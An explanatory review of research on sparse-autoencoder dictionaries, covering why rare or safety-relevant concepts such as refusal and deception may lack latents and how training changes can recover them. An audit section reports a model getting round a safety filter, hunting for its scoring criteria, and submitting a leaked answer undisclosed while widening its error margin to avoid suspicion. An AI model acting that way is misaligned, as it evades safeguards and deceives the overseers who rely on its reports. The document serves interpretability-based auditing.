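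The researchers prove a version of this for dictionaries whose loss is close enough to the best possible. Such a dictionary is certain to recover an atom if the atom's frequency is at least some constant times the combined frequency of all the atoms ranked below the *N*th, where *N* is the dictionary's width. This condition is hard for a rare concept to meet. If the *i*th most common atom has a frequency proportional to *i*^−1.5, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only as the cube root of the width. For 131,072 latents, that is about 51 times an unknown constant. In the researchers' simulations, dictionaries recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

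They then trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary, and the rest lacked one in at least one larger dictionary. Matching latents by when they fired, instead of by direction, gave 60% for one model and 66% for the other. Latents for more common concepts were more likely to persist.

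This is consistent with the low overlap between random starts. In Paulo and Belrose's test, 30% of 131,000 latents matched, or about 39,000. In the test by Peng and colleagues, 70% of 4,096 matched, or about 2,900. Large dictionaries could therefore share common concepts even if most of their other latents differ. However, the two tests used different models and different definitions of a match.

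The theory also predicts that a general concept lost through splitting will return in a wide enough dictionary. Peng and colleagues found an example in text beginning with the letter "a". The table shows how often the best latent for "a" fired on text with four different beginnings.

| Width | "ab" | "ap" | "as" | "ah" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% | 100% |
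| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% | 100% |

They explain the dip with a family of concepts such as "pet", "dog" and "cat". A single latent for the family fires on every pet. With two latents, the best choice is one for dogs and one for cats, each including the "pet" direction, so the general latent disappears. With three, "pet" can have its own latent as well. Adding a latent can therefore remove a general concept from the best allocation, which the simple allocation rule does not allow for. The third latent is useful only if the strengths of "pet" and "dog" vary separately, because two latents already reconstruct everything if those strengths always rise and fall together.

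The researchers let 32 latents fire in the smaller dictionaries and 128 in the largest, so the rows of the table differ in more than width. When they let 128 fire in the smaller ones too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mainly result from letting too few latents fire, and they suspect the same happened in the large Claude dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues were less optimistic because they found that changing the width or the sparsity was not enough to remove absorption. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested their predictions on the residual stream, where Chanin and colleagues did most of their work.

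### Training methods that protect general concepts

Matryoshka dictionaries discourage absorption because each of their nested groups has to reconstruct the activations by itself. If the smallest group contains a "starts with S" latent but not a "short" latent, it can't rely on the "short" latent to represent that word. In an artificial test in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an ordinary dictionary absorbed a general concept into its special cases, and a Matryoshka dictionary of the same size did not. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* cautions that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful latents will reappear in another training run.

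*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary design and adds a penalty for dividing one concept among latents with similar directions. The penalty squares each latent's strengths across a batch of data, adds the squares and takes the square root. If a concept occurs 100 times at strength 1, the penalty for a single latent is √100, or 10. If two latents handle 50 cases each, the penalty is √50 for each, or 14.1 in total. The usual penalty on total strength is 100 either way, so it doesn't discourage the split. The new penalty applies only to latents that point in similar directions, because otherwise it would also push unrelated concepts into one latent.

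On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and five training runs for each method, the new penalty cut the average absorption score from 0.191 to 0.066. Matryoshka dictionaries did better still, at 0.036, but reconstructed the activations less well (0.960 against 0.963, where 1 is perfect). Jin and colleagues consider their method the better compromise for that reason, though the difference was small. On two larger models, the new penalty had the lower absorption score on one and Matryoshka dictionaries on the other.

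A penalty computed over a batch might neglect rare concepts, since they seldom appear in it. To check this, Jin and colleagues compared absorption across the 26 letters and found that rare letters were absorbed no more than common ones. Q, J and X had absorption rates below 0.1, and if anything the rate rose slightly with frequency. However, their plot is labeled as a plain BatchTopK dictionary, so they may have measured absorption without the new penalty.

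Even the rarest first letter is far more common than a concept that occurs once in millions of tokens. A rare general concept might escape absorption in a smaller dictionary because its special cases are even rarer, so few of them have latents that could fire in place of the general one. A wider dictionary would have latents for more of these special cases.

### What this means for a broad "harm" latent

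Suppose a small dictionary has one latent that fires on all kinds of harmful requests. A larger dictionary might have separate latents for malware, poisons and fraud, each of which includes the general "harm" direction. The broad latent would then fire only on the remaining harmful requests. An auditor who relied on it to flag harmful requests would see fewer flags with the larger dictionary, even if the model's behaviour had not changed.

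Reading the examples on which the broad latent fires would not reveal the missing cases, because every example would still be a harmful request. The missing cases would probably be the most common kinds of harm, since those get their own latents first. An auditor can list many of these kinds in advance and monitor their latents too. An unusual kind of harm without its own latent might still activate the broad one, unless the broad latent had split completely into narrower ones.

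Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption matters most where a latent has to track a behaviour such as deception reliably. But the experiments here used letters, weekdays and place names, so it is unknown how much a real "harm" latent would fragment. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* recommends trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. An auditor may need a small dictionary to flag broad concepts and a large one to identify rare, specific ones. Bussmann and Leask merged dictionaries of different widths into one with about 40,000 latents. It reconstructed GPT-2's activations better than an ordinary dictionary of 98,304 latents, although many more latents fired on each token.

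## Are safety-relevant concepts missed more than others?

The training loss doesn't depend on how dangerous a concept is, so a dictionary is more likely to miss a safety-relevant concept only if the concept is rarer than others, the model represents it more weakly, or the dictionary's training data doesn't contain it.

A wider dictionary can help with a rare concept, but not with one that never occurs in the training data, because a latent for that concept would never lower the training loss.

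Concepts that a model represents weakly can still be important to what it does. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The latents for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five with the largest effect on the answer, Sacramento, yet they ranked only 97th and 70th by activation strength. Only three of the ten strongest latents were among the ten most influential. The dictionary had still learned latents for these concepts, but a concept's weight in the loss depends on its strength, not its influence on the answer. It is unclear whether models represent safety-relevant concepts, such as their own deception, more weakly than others.

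### Talk about a danger and the model's own conduct

Danger is a common topic in ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues remark that Claude must have been trained on countless stories of betrayal, flattery and killer robots. Most of the passages that activated their safety-relevant latents most strongly are about people. The "treacherous turns" latent fired on text about a company that changes its behaviour once a takeover is complete, and about a prosecutor who goes back on his word after a confession. The "biding time" latent fired on dialogue about waiting for revenge, and the "sycophantic praise" latent on a toast to the Emperor Nero.

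An auditor is especially interested in the model's own conduct, such as whether it is deceiving the user, has noticed that it is being tested, or is responding to a trigger that someone planted during training. Web text contains very few examples of such conduct. The trigger is an extreme case, since whoever plants it will probably choose a phrase that doesn't come up by accident. The web text used to train a dictionary may therefore never contain the phrase or produce the model's reaction to it.

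How much this matters depends on how the model represents its own conduct. If it uses the same direction for its own lies as for lies in a novel, novels provide enough examples for a dictionary to learn that direction, but an auditor must then tell the two kinds of lie apart. If the model has a separate direction for its own lies, including it would not lower the training loss of a dictionary trained on novels. A model could also use both a shared direction and a separate one, in which case the dictionary might find only the shared one.

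Templeton and colleagues found some evidence that abstract discussion of a danger and actual instances of it can share a latent. Their latent for security vulnerabilities fired both on discussions of the subject and on vulnerable code. They hope that a dictionary trained on text that discusses a danger abstractly will also detect actual instances. Vulnerable code is common on the web, though, so the training text probably included both. Images are a harder test because the dictionaries were trained only on text, but the backdoor latent still fired on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive.

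The dictionaries' training text also contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. Many latents still fired when the researchers asked Claude about itself, for example, how it felt. The researchers removed those that also fired on a question about the weather. The remaining latents included ones for an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, for ghosts and souls, for being trapped, and for people who say they are fine without meaning it.

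A dictionary can return a readable result for a situation it was never trained on, but only by using concepts learned elsewhere. The researchers warn against taking such latents literally. For example, a model might use its "dangerous AI" latent simply to explain that its developers trained it to be harmless.

### A missing latent for harmful requests

The most direct evidence that a dictionary can miss a safety-relevant concept comes from studying refusal. Earlier research found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. To find this direction, researchers average the activations at the end of harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. They can then check whether a dictionary can express the direction with a few latents.

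Researchers did this in 2024 for Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model from Alibaba. They computed the refusal direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. They then trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the same middle layer, using 400 million tokens for each. One used text from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations. They kept all other settings the same and put the Pile text into the model's chat format, as if a user had typed it, so that both dictionaries saw the markers that separate a request from a reply.

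For each dictionary, they ranked the latents by how differently they fired on harmful and harmless requests. They then looked for the weighted sum of the top latents that came closest to the refusal direction. It took more than 32 latents from the web-text dictionary to get closer to that direction than a single latent from the chat dictionary.

This large gap barely showed up in general measures of quality. On conversations, the chat dictionary explained 81% of the variation in the activations and the web-text dictionary 75%. On web text, the web-text dictionary explained 81% and the chat dictionary 74%.

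The two highest-ranked latents in the chat dictionary fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The second often did so when the request was sexual. The top two in the web-text dictionary had no obvious connection with refusal. One fired on chat markers, often at the end of a reply, and the other on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The web-text latent whose direction was closest to the refusal direction often fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and seemed to represent talk about harm in general rather than requests for help with it.

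The researchers suggest that frequency explains the difference. Harmful subjects are common in the Pile but harmful instructions are much rarer, so giving them one of the dictionary's 32,768 latents would lower the loss too little to be worthwhile. They offer this as an intuition and did not count how often harmful instructions occurred. The web-text dictionary did have a latent that fired at the end of harmless instructions. This fits their explanation, because they had presented every passage of the Pile as an instruction, which made harmless instructions common in the training data.

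A rough calculation also makes the explanation plausible. If the threshold found for Claude applied here, a dictionary of this width would have an even chance of resolving a concept that occurs about 30 times per million tokens. If a request and its reply average 400 tokens, and the concept is present on one token of each harmful exchange, about one request in 80 would have to be harmful for the concept to occur that often. Conversations with a public chatbot might reach that rate, but articles and computer code presented as instructions almost certainly would not.

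Two further comparisons suggest that the training data is the cause. The researchers trained another pair of dictionaries on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training. The one trained on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model dictionary trained on web text. A dictionary trained only on users' requests also did better than the web-text dictionary, despite using a quarter as many tokens.

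The experiment used only one small model, with one training run for each dataset. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries can differ greatly when only their random initialization changes, so another run on web text might have produced a better latent. The researchers also did not vary the dictionary width, so it is unknown whether a larger web-text dictionary would have resolved harmful requests.

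The experiment also had no harmless concept for comparison. A dictionary trained on conversations would presumably represent requests for recipes better too. The results show that unsuitable training data can leave a safety-relevant concept without a latent, but they don't show that such concepts are missed more than others that are equally specific to conversation.

### Safety-relevant concepts that ordinary text covers

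The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries contain many safety-relevant latents, even though their training data had no chat-formatted conversations. In the smallest dictionary, with about a million latents, Templeton and colleagues found latents for unsafe code, sycophantic praise, secrecy, and openness and honesty. Their examples from the largest include narrower subjects, such as biological weapons, scam emails and treacherous turns. This pattern would fit the idea that frequency decides which concepts get latents, but the researchers do not report whether the smallest dictionary lacked latents for the narrower subjects.

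They also found that the latent that contributed most to Claude's refusal to explain how to make methamphetamine was a general harm latent, which fired on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. This resembles the result for Qwen, where the web-text latent closest to the refusal direction also seemed to represent harm in general.

We cannot infer from these examples what share of safety-relevant concepts the dictionaries resolved. The researchers chose subjects and looked for latents that fired on suitable prompts. For some subjects, such as AIs that pretend to be good, they had Claude write the prompts. They describe latents they found but don't report how many searches failed. For chemical elements, by contrast, they started with a list of names and counted how many had a latent.

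### Does fine-tuning create new concepts?

Developers turn a base model into a chat model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on instructions, conversations and human judgements of its answers. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing concepts are active. If it instead gave the model entirely new concepts, a dictionary trained on the base model would miss them.

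They tested this on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. For three layers of each base model, they trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents on 2 billion tokens of web text. When they applied the dictionaries to conversations, the unexplained share of the variation rose by about 5%. Switching to the chat model's activations added another 2–3%. As in the earlier Qwen experiment, changing the text increased the unexplained share more than changing the model did. For the Qwen2.5 dictionaries, the unexplained share barely rose, which they attribute to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data.

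These results could arise because fine-tuning barely alters the activations. To check, the researchers gave both models in each pair the same web text and kept only the roughly 13–17% of tokens on which their activations clearly differed. On these tokens, the dictionary's squared error on the chat model was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, so the dictionary captured some of what fine-tuning had changed.

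It did so largely with different latents. The researchers divided the number of latents that fired for both models by the number that fired for either, and got values between 0.1 and 0.5. About 100 latents fire on each token, so the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them. The researchers call this change feature drift.

Refusal is a hard test for the theory because base models do not reliably refuse harmful requests. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues selected the latents that fired more on harmful requests than on harmless ones and combined them to approximate the refusal direction. The table shows the cosine similarity between their approximation and the refusal direction. The last column shows the similarity when they selected latents by their activity in the base model instead.

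| Latents combined | Similarity, selected in chat model | Similarity, selected in base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Only five of the 64 latents appeared in both selections, so fine-tuning had changed which latents respond to harmful requests. Even the best combination left about three quarters of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained. It still strongly affected whether the model refused, which suggests that it contained much of what matters for the behaviour.

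These results support feature drift, since a dictionary trained before the model had learned to refuse could represent part of the refusal direction. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, also used dictionaries trained on base models. They found separate sets of latents for harm and for refusal in two chat models.

But an auditor who reads latents one at a time would have trouble finding refusal in the Gemma dictionary. The latent that responded most to harmful requests was nearly at right angles to the refusal direction. The Gemma dictionary was twice as wide as the ones for Qwen1.5 and had five times as much training data. A dictionary can therefore have only a modest loss in average reconstruction and still represent one important behaviour poorly.

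### What dictionaries have contributed to audits

Anthropic has found dictionaries useful in several audits, which would be surprising if they regularly lacked latents for a model's own misconduct. In February 2026, Anthropic listed dictionary latents among the practical tools it had tried in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one investigation from that audit. Researchers gave Claude a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, which raised the question of whether it was being deceptive. The dictionary's latents showed that Claude had worked out a number ending in 91 while reading the problem, before it used the tool. This earlier answer influenced the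 reply more than the tool's result did. Latents for ordinary arithmetic therefore helped to explain the suspicious behaviour.

The April 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview used latents for misconduct directly. Anthropic trained a dictionary on a version of the model from post-training, the stage after it has learned from general text. The researchers listed concepts including deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested, and used contrasting examples to find latents for them. They then sampled training transcripts and flagged those in which a latent's activity was in the top 1% compared with a reference set.

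In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" latent fired while the model searched the file system for its scoring criteria. In another, the model couldn't complete a task with the tools it had been given, and latents for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security fired as it found another way to run commands.

In a separate investigation, a model was told not to read certain database records, because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying latents fired during the search, which suggests that the exposure was accidental. Once the answer appeared, latents for cheating and for having privileged information fired strongly. The model then submitted the leaked number without disclosing the leak, and widened the margin of error so that the result would not look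 suspicious. Latents for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation fired as it did this.

These are cases of the model's own conduct, so a dictionary can have latents that respond to such conduct. The same latents also fired when the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction, and Anthropic had to filter out those transcripts. This fits the idea that models partly use the same representation for discussing a behavior and engaging in it. But the description of the method does not include what text the dictionary was trained on. If that text included transcripts of the model at work, the latents could have come from examples of conduct, and a dictionary trained only on web text might not have had them.

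A relevant latent also does not reveal everything about the model's attitude. In another transcript, a safety filter blocked Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired, although the text mentioned none of these. Anthropic concluded that these latents showed the model was circumventing a check, but did not show that it considered this wrong.

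To measure how often Mythos Preview privately suspected it was being tested, the researchers used probes and an activation verbalizer (a copy of the model trained to describe activations in words) rather than the sparse dictionary. They found signs of such awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, and in most of these the model didn't mention it. The dictionary may still have had a latent for it, since this kind of awareness was on the list of concepts for the transcript search.

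A natural language autoencoder adds a second model to rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports testing this method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to be misaligned. A single hidden motivation led the model to put chocolate in every recipe, ask for tips and break coding conventions, among dozens of other odd behaviours. An auditor succeeded by identifying that motivation.

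In earlier experiments with this model, some interpretability tools let auditors win, but only by helping them trace the odd behaviour to the data that caused it. In the new test, auditors had no access to that data, and the SAEs and natural language autoencoders had learned only from generic text. Auditors won 12–15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

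Both methods had the same kind of training data, so training on generic text alone does not explain the difference. The dictionary may have lacked the necessary latents, or the auditors may have failed to find or interpret them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that dictionaries can have unpredictable gaps in coverage. They also found that the verbal explanations generally agreed with the active latents but were often more specific.

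By September 2026, Anthropic was relying more on the newer method, natural language autoencoders. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes using them to analyze the model's internals and does not mention dictionaries in that analysis. A verbal explanation is easier to read than a list of latents, so this shift doesn't mean that dictionaries had failed. But the newer method takes much more computation, and Anthropic says that generating hundreds of tokens for each activation makes it impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

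Successful audits are limited evidence about coverage in any case, because they don't show what a search based on latents overlooked.

### In what sense could the gap be systematic?

The evidence does not suggest that dictionaries generally neglect dangerous subjects. Web text covers many of them well, and even the smallest Claude dictionary had several latents related to them.

There is more support for the narrower claim that when a dictionary is trained on web text and then used to audit a chat assistant, concepts specific to an assistant's situation are rarer in training than in use. Many of the concepts that matter most to an auditor are specific to that situation. The gap would be systematic because it follows from the choice of data, but it would also affect harmless concepts, such as a user wanting a shorter answer. Feature drift and shared representations reduce the gap by an unknown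 amount.

None of these studies tests whether dictionaries miss safety-relevant concepts more often than ordinary concepts of equal frequency and strength. It is therefore unknown whether the abstractness of concepts such as deception makes dictionaries more likely to miss them.

Comparing safety-relevant concepts with ordinary ones would be difficult. A word search would miss most cases of deception, so researchers would have to read each passage and judge whether someone is deceiving someone else. They would then have to find ordinary concepts that are as common and as strong as deception, and similarly abstract.

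## What changes to training give rare concepts a latent?

In the allocation model, whether a concept gets the next latent depends on its frequency and on how much loss that latent would remove. Researchers can therefore make a rare concept more likely to get a latent by raising its frequency in the training data, giving more weight to the tokens where it occurs, or reserving some latents for rare concepts. They can also add latents to a finished dictionary. Natural gradients, which Vafaii and colleagues use, speed up the learning of rare concepts but don't change which allocation has the lowest loss.

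### Adding text on a chosen subject

In September 2024, researchers at Anthropic looked for latents specific to biological weapons in their 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet and found few. The most relevant latents covered dangerous and illegal items in general. After the researchers added synthetic text about biological weapons to the dictionary's training mix, the latent that best predicted whether a prompt was harmful fired on one specific aspect of the subject, and another important latent fired on a different one.

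This test used a large commercial model, but the researchers ask readers to treat it like a preliminary experiment a colleague describes at a lab meeting. They don't say how much text they added or which latents the dictionary lost.

Adding a small amount of specialized text to the training mix can make a rare concept much more frequent. Suppose a concept occurs once per billion tokens in ordinary text and once per 10,000 tokens in a special collection. If the collection makes up 1% of the mix, the concept occurs about once per million tokens, a thousand times as often as before. By the rule found for Claude, the dictionary would then need about a million alive latents, instead of a billion, for an even chance of resolving the concept. Concepts absent from the collection would become only 1% rarer.

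The earlier example of four concepts, in which A is the most common and D the rarest, shows where the new latents come from. The table gives the best allocation of 100 latents when researchers raise D's frequency in the training data, and the resulting loss on ordinary text.

| D per million training tokens | A | B | C | D | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 196 |
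| 4 | 71 | 22 | 6 | 1 | 197 |
| 100 | 67 | 21 | 6 | 6 | 207 |

Making D four times as common is enough to give it a latent. That latent comes from A, which has enough others that losing one matters little. Making D a hundred times as common gives it six latents, and the loss on ordinary text rises by almost 6%. In this example the new latents come from common concepts because those have many. If every concept needed only one, they would come from concepts just above the threshold, each of which would lose its only latent.

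Researchers need to know the subject and have text about it, but they don't need to know the concept beforehand. The added text also raises the frequency of everything else in it, including any phrases typical of synthetic writing, and the dictionary may use latents for those. Training on conversations instead of web text works the same way, as the experiment on refusal in Qwen showed.

Selecting training activations for diversity can also change how often concepts appear, without targeting a particular subject. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with random sampling. Random sampling generally gave better reconstruction, while diversity-based sampling often gave latents that a language model could describe more accurately. Neither measure shows whether rare concepts gained latents.

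### Training on one subject alone

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained dictionaries only on medical text. They used about 195,000 questions (about 50 million tokens), mostly from medical exams, and took activations from one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Their dictionaries explained about 15–20% more of the variation than the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries.

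The medical dictionaries had latents for infectious mononucleosis, hair cells in the ear and fractures of the femur. The researchers' examples from a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 32,000 latents include ones for the word "often", forms of "get" and the articles "a" and "an". The allocation rule predicts this difference, because words like "often" are common in all kinds of text while mononucleosis is common only in medical text, though these are examples rather than a count.

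O'Neill and colleagues also tried to predict each dictionary's reconstruction error from the activations with a linear map. If a dictionary has missed many concepts that are represented as linear directions, the map should predict much of the error. It predicted less of the error for the medical dictionaries, and they conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn every concept a subject requires. The test is too weak to support that conclusion, because very rare concepts barely affect the average error.

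Every concept outside medicine loses capacity under this approach, unless it also appears in medical questions. An auditor would need a separate dictionary for each subject of concern. Within medicine, common diseases still get latents before rare ones.

Training on small collections of text also makes latents less reproducible. When Ghosh and colleagues trained BatchTopK dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents passed a strict one-to-one matching test after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction often came close to its final quality with much less data. A dictionary trained on one small collection can therefore reconstruct the model's activations on its subject well and still have many latents that another training run would not reproduce.

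### Adding latents without removing any

In 2024, researchers compared three ways of adapting a general dictionary for Gemma 2B to a school or college subject, using between 1 million and 10 million tokens of textbooks. They continued training the general dictionary on the textbooks, trained a small new dictionary from scratch, or trained a small new dictionary on the general one's errors. In the third method, the new dictionary learns to produce **x** − **x̂**, where **x** is the activations and **x̂** is the general dictionary's reconstruction of them, so its latents only have to cover what the general dictionary missed.

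Continued training and training from scratch restored slightly more of the model's performance on the textbooks. But continued training hardly changed the latents, which fired on the same passages as before and had the same interpretations. The dictionary became a little better at physics, for example, without gaining latents for physics concepts. The dictionary trained on errors had latents that fired more rarely on web text and looked less like existing ones. In a blind test, two researchers rated its latents as more specific to the subject than those of the small dictionary trained from scratch.

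An auditor should therefore not take better reconstruction of a subject as proof that the dictionary has new latents for it. The comparison covered only one model and a few subjects, and the ratings were subjective.

In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on larger models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the general dictionary fixed and trained 1,024 extra latents on its errors, using a billion tokens each of chemistry, Russian text and United Nations debates. The table gives their results for Qwen on the debates, and a score of 1 would mean perfect reconstruction.

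| Method | Variation explained, debates | Variation explained, general text | Latents firing per token, debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| General dictionary alone | 0.695 | 0.719 | 56 |
| Extra latents trained on errors | 0.774 | 0.719 | 61 |
| Extra latents added to the dictionary itself | 0.774 | 0.716 | 64 |
| Continued training of all latents | 0.850 | 0.515 | 50 |

Continued training gave the best reconstruction of the debates but made the dictionary much worse on general text. With a fixed general dictionary, no existing concept loses its latent, so the method has house monotonicity by design. However, the dictionary becomes wider, and about five more latents fire on each token of the chosen subject. Training on errors was only slightly better than adding new latents to the dictionary, so most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the old latents fixed.

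Koriagin and colleagues also combined the extra latents for all three subjects. Together, these latents explained 0.770 of the variation on the debates and 0.715 on general text, nearly as much as with the debate latents alone. This suggests an auditor could build a collection of add-ons, one for each subject. But the researchers measured average reconstruction and did not check whether particular rare concepts had gained a latent. A billion tokens is also far more text than an auditor is likely to have about, say, a model deceiving its users.

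### Finding the text from a few examples

When text on a subject is scarce, researchers can search for more of it in the model's own training data. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) do this in *Decoding Dark Matter* to train what they call Specialized SAEs. They start with a small seed set of examples, retrieve similar passages from a large collection and continue training a general dictionary on those passages.

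For physics, the seed set contained about 9,200 tokens from research papers. The researchers used it to retrieve 13.9 million tokens from a large collection of web text, then trained a 16,384-latent dictionary for Gemma 2B on them for another 1,000 steps. They compared several search methods. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the seed set. Dense retrieval uses a language model to turn each passage into a list of numbers and finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the seed set's, so it can find relevant passages that use different words.

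Dense retrieval worked better than keyword search, especially when the researchers tested the dictionary on physics text in a different format. They also reranked the retrieved passages by how much training on each would help with the seed set, but this added little. Training repeatedly on the seed set itself improved results on similar papers but made them worse on the other format, probably because the dictionary learned the papers' layout.

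To see whether rare concepts had benefited, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten next tokens that each latent's direction most promotes, and counted a token as covered if it appeared on any list. The specialized dictionary covered a clearly larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers than a dictionary with the same extra training on unselected web text, and many of the additional tokens were physics terms. They found the same pattern with toxic text.

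This measure depends on the latents' directions, not on when they fire. In the comparison on textbooks, continued training left the latents' meanings unchanged. A small shift in a latent's direction could bring a physics term into its top ten even if the latent still fires on something much broader. This makes the result weaker evidence than testing whether a latent fires specifically on the term.

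The researchers also tested their method on a practical problem, using Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, but all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it could rely on gender. Its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession was 24.4%. To specialize the dictionaries, the researchers retrieved 8 million tokens, using just five biographies as the seed set. They then switched off the latents through which gender most affected the classifier's answer.

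| Dictionary | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of its width | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialized, cut to an eighth of its width | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Specialization raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, but retraining the classifier reduced the advantage to half a point. The gain lasted after retraining only when the researchers had cut the dictionary to 4,096 latents, which suggests that specialization helps most when a dictionary has too few relevant latents. But gender is not a rare concept in biographies, so this mainly tests how precisely researchers can edit a model. The researchers also used a tiny model, Pythia 70M, and chose which latents to switch off using labelled biographies from a balanced set.

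An auditor who uses this recipe needs at least a few examples of the concept or its subject. The collection being searched must also contain examples of the concept. If it has no text in which a model hides its aims from its developers, the search will probably return stories and articles about the subject instead.

### Giving the worst tokens more weight

Continued training on selected text still minimizes an average, so the commonest concepts in the subject come first. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried tilted empirical risk minimization, which replaces the average with

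*L̃*(*t*) = (1/*t*) log [ (1/*B*) Σᵢ *e*^(*tL*ᵢ) ]

where *L*ᵢ is the loss on token *i*, *B* is the number of tokens in the batch and *t* is the tilt. When *t* is close to zero, *e*^(*tL*) is about 1 + *tL*, and the formula reduces to the ordinary average. As *t* goes to infinity, the largest term outweighs all the others, and the result approaches the largest loss in the batch. A tilt of minus infinity would give the smallest loss.

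The tilt multiplies each token's gradient by a weight proportional to *e*^(*tL*ᵢ). Suppose 99 tokens in a batch of 100 have a loss of 1, and the other has a loss of 5 because it contains a concept with no latent.

| Tilt *t* | Tilted loss | Weight of the token with the missing concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.43 | 36% |
| 2 | 2.71 | 97% |
| 10 | 4.54 | over 99.99% |

With a tilt of 2, training would concentrate almost entirely on the missing concept. Nobody has to name the concept or find text about it beforehand, so the method is attractive to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for.

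Tilting only changes the weights within a batch, so it can't help a rare concept in the many batches that lack it. With batches of 4,096 tokens, as in the physics experiment, a concept that occurs once per million tokens would receive about 0.4% of the total weight over training, even if its token took all the weight whenever it appeared. That is 4,096 times its usual share, but a concept that occurs once per billion tokens would still receive only 0.0004%. Tilting also weights each token by its whole loss, so if the model represents a concept weakly, missing it may not raise the loss enough for the token to get extra weight.

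Muhamed and colleagues first tested tilting on a dictionary of only 64 latents, for a million-parameter model trained on simple stories. They set the tilt to a billion, so training in effect minimized the largest loss in each batch. The dictionary's errors on rare tokens were smaller and varied less, but its average error was slightly higher. Some latents narrowed to rare concepts, while others broadened to cover a mixture of rare and common ones.

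They then used tilting to specialize the physics dictionary for Gemma 2B. The more they tilted, the larger the share of covered tokens that were rare. But they scaled each curve to the dictionary's own total, so this doesn't establish that the dictionary covered more rare tokens. With a typical number of latents firing, replacing the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction harmed the model's predictions about as much with tilting as without. With tilting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions of the latents also predicted more accurately when those latents would fire.

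The researchers attribute the better descriptions to broader latents. In their view, tilting trades precision for recall, which makes it better for flagging possible problems than for controlling one specific concept. A latent that fires on a rare concept and on many other things does not isolate the concept, but it might still prompt an auditor to look more closely. Tilting also takes more computation, can be numerically unstable and may slow training. When the number of firing latents was very large or very small, tilting could raise the average loss or leave many latents inactive.

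A more basic objection is that high loss doesn't always mean a concept is missing. A token can also have a high loss because the text is garbled, or because its activations are unusual in a way that no latent could capture. *Quantum Learning with Tunable Loss Functions* (2025) describes the tilt as a way to adjust how sensitive a model is to outliers, and outliers include noise. Suppose one of the 99 ordinary tokens in the example is noise with a loss of 6 that no latent can reduce. The missing concept then gets 18% of the weight with a tilt of 1, 12% with a tilt of 2, and less than 0.01% with a tilt of 10. A very high tilt can therefore direct nearly all of training to a token that no latent can help with, whereas the ordinary allocation rule at least gives latents to concepts where they reduce the loss.

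### Weighting the parts of the activations

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also changes how the loss adds up errors, but for a different purpose. It weights the error in each dimension of the activations, giving larger weights to dimensions that seem to represent a single concept than to those that mix several.

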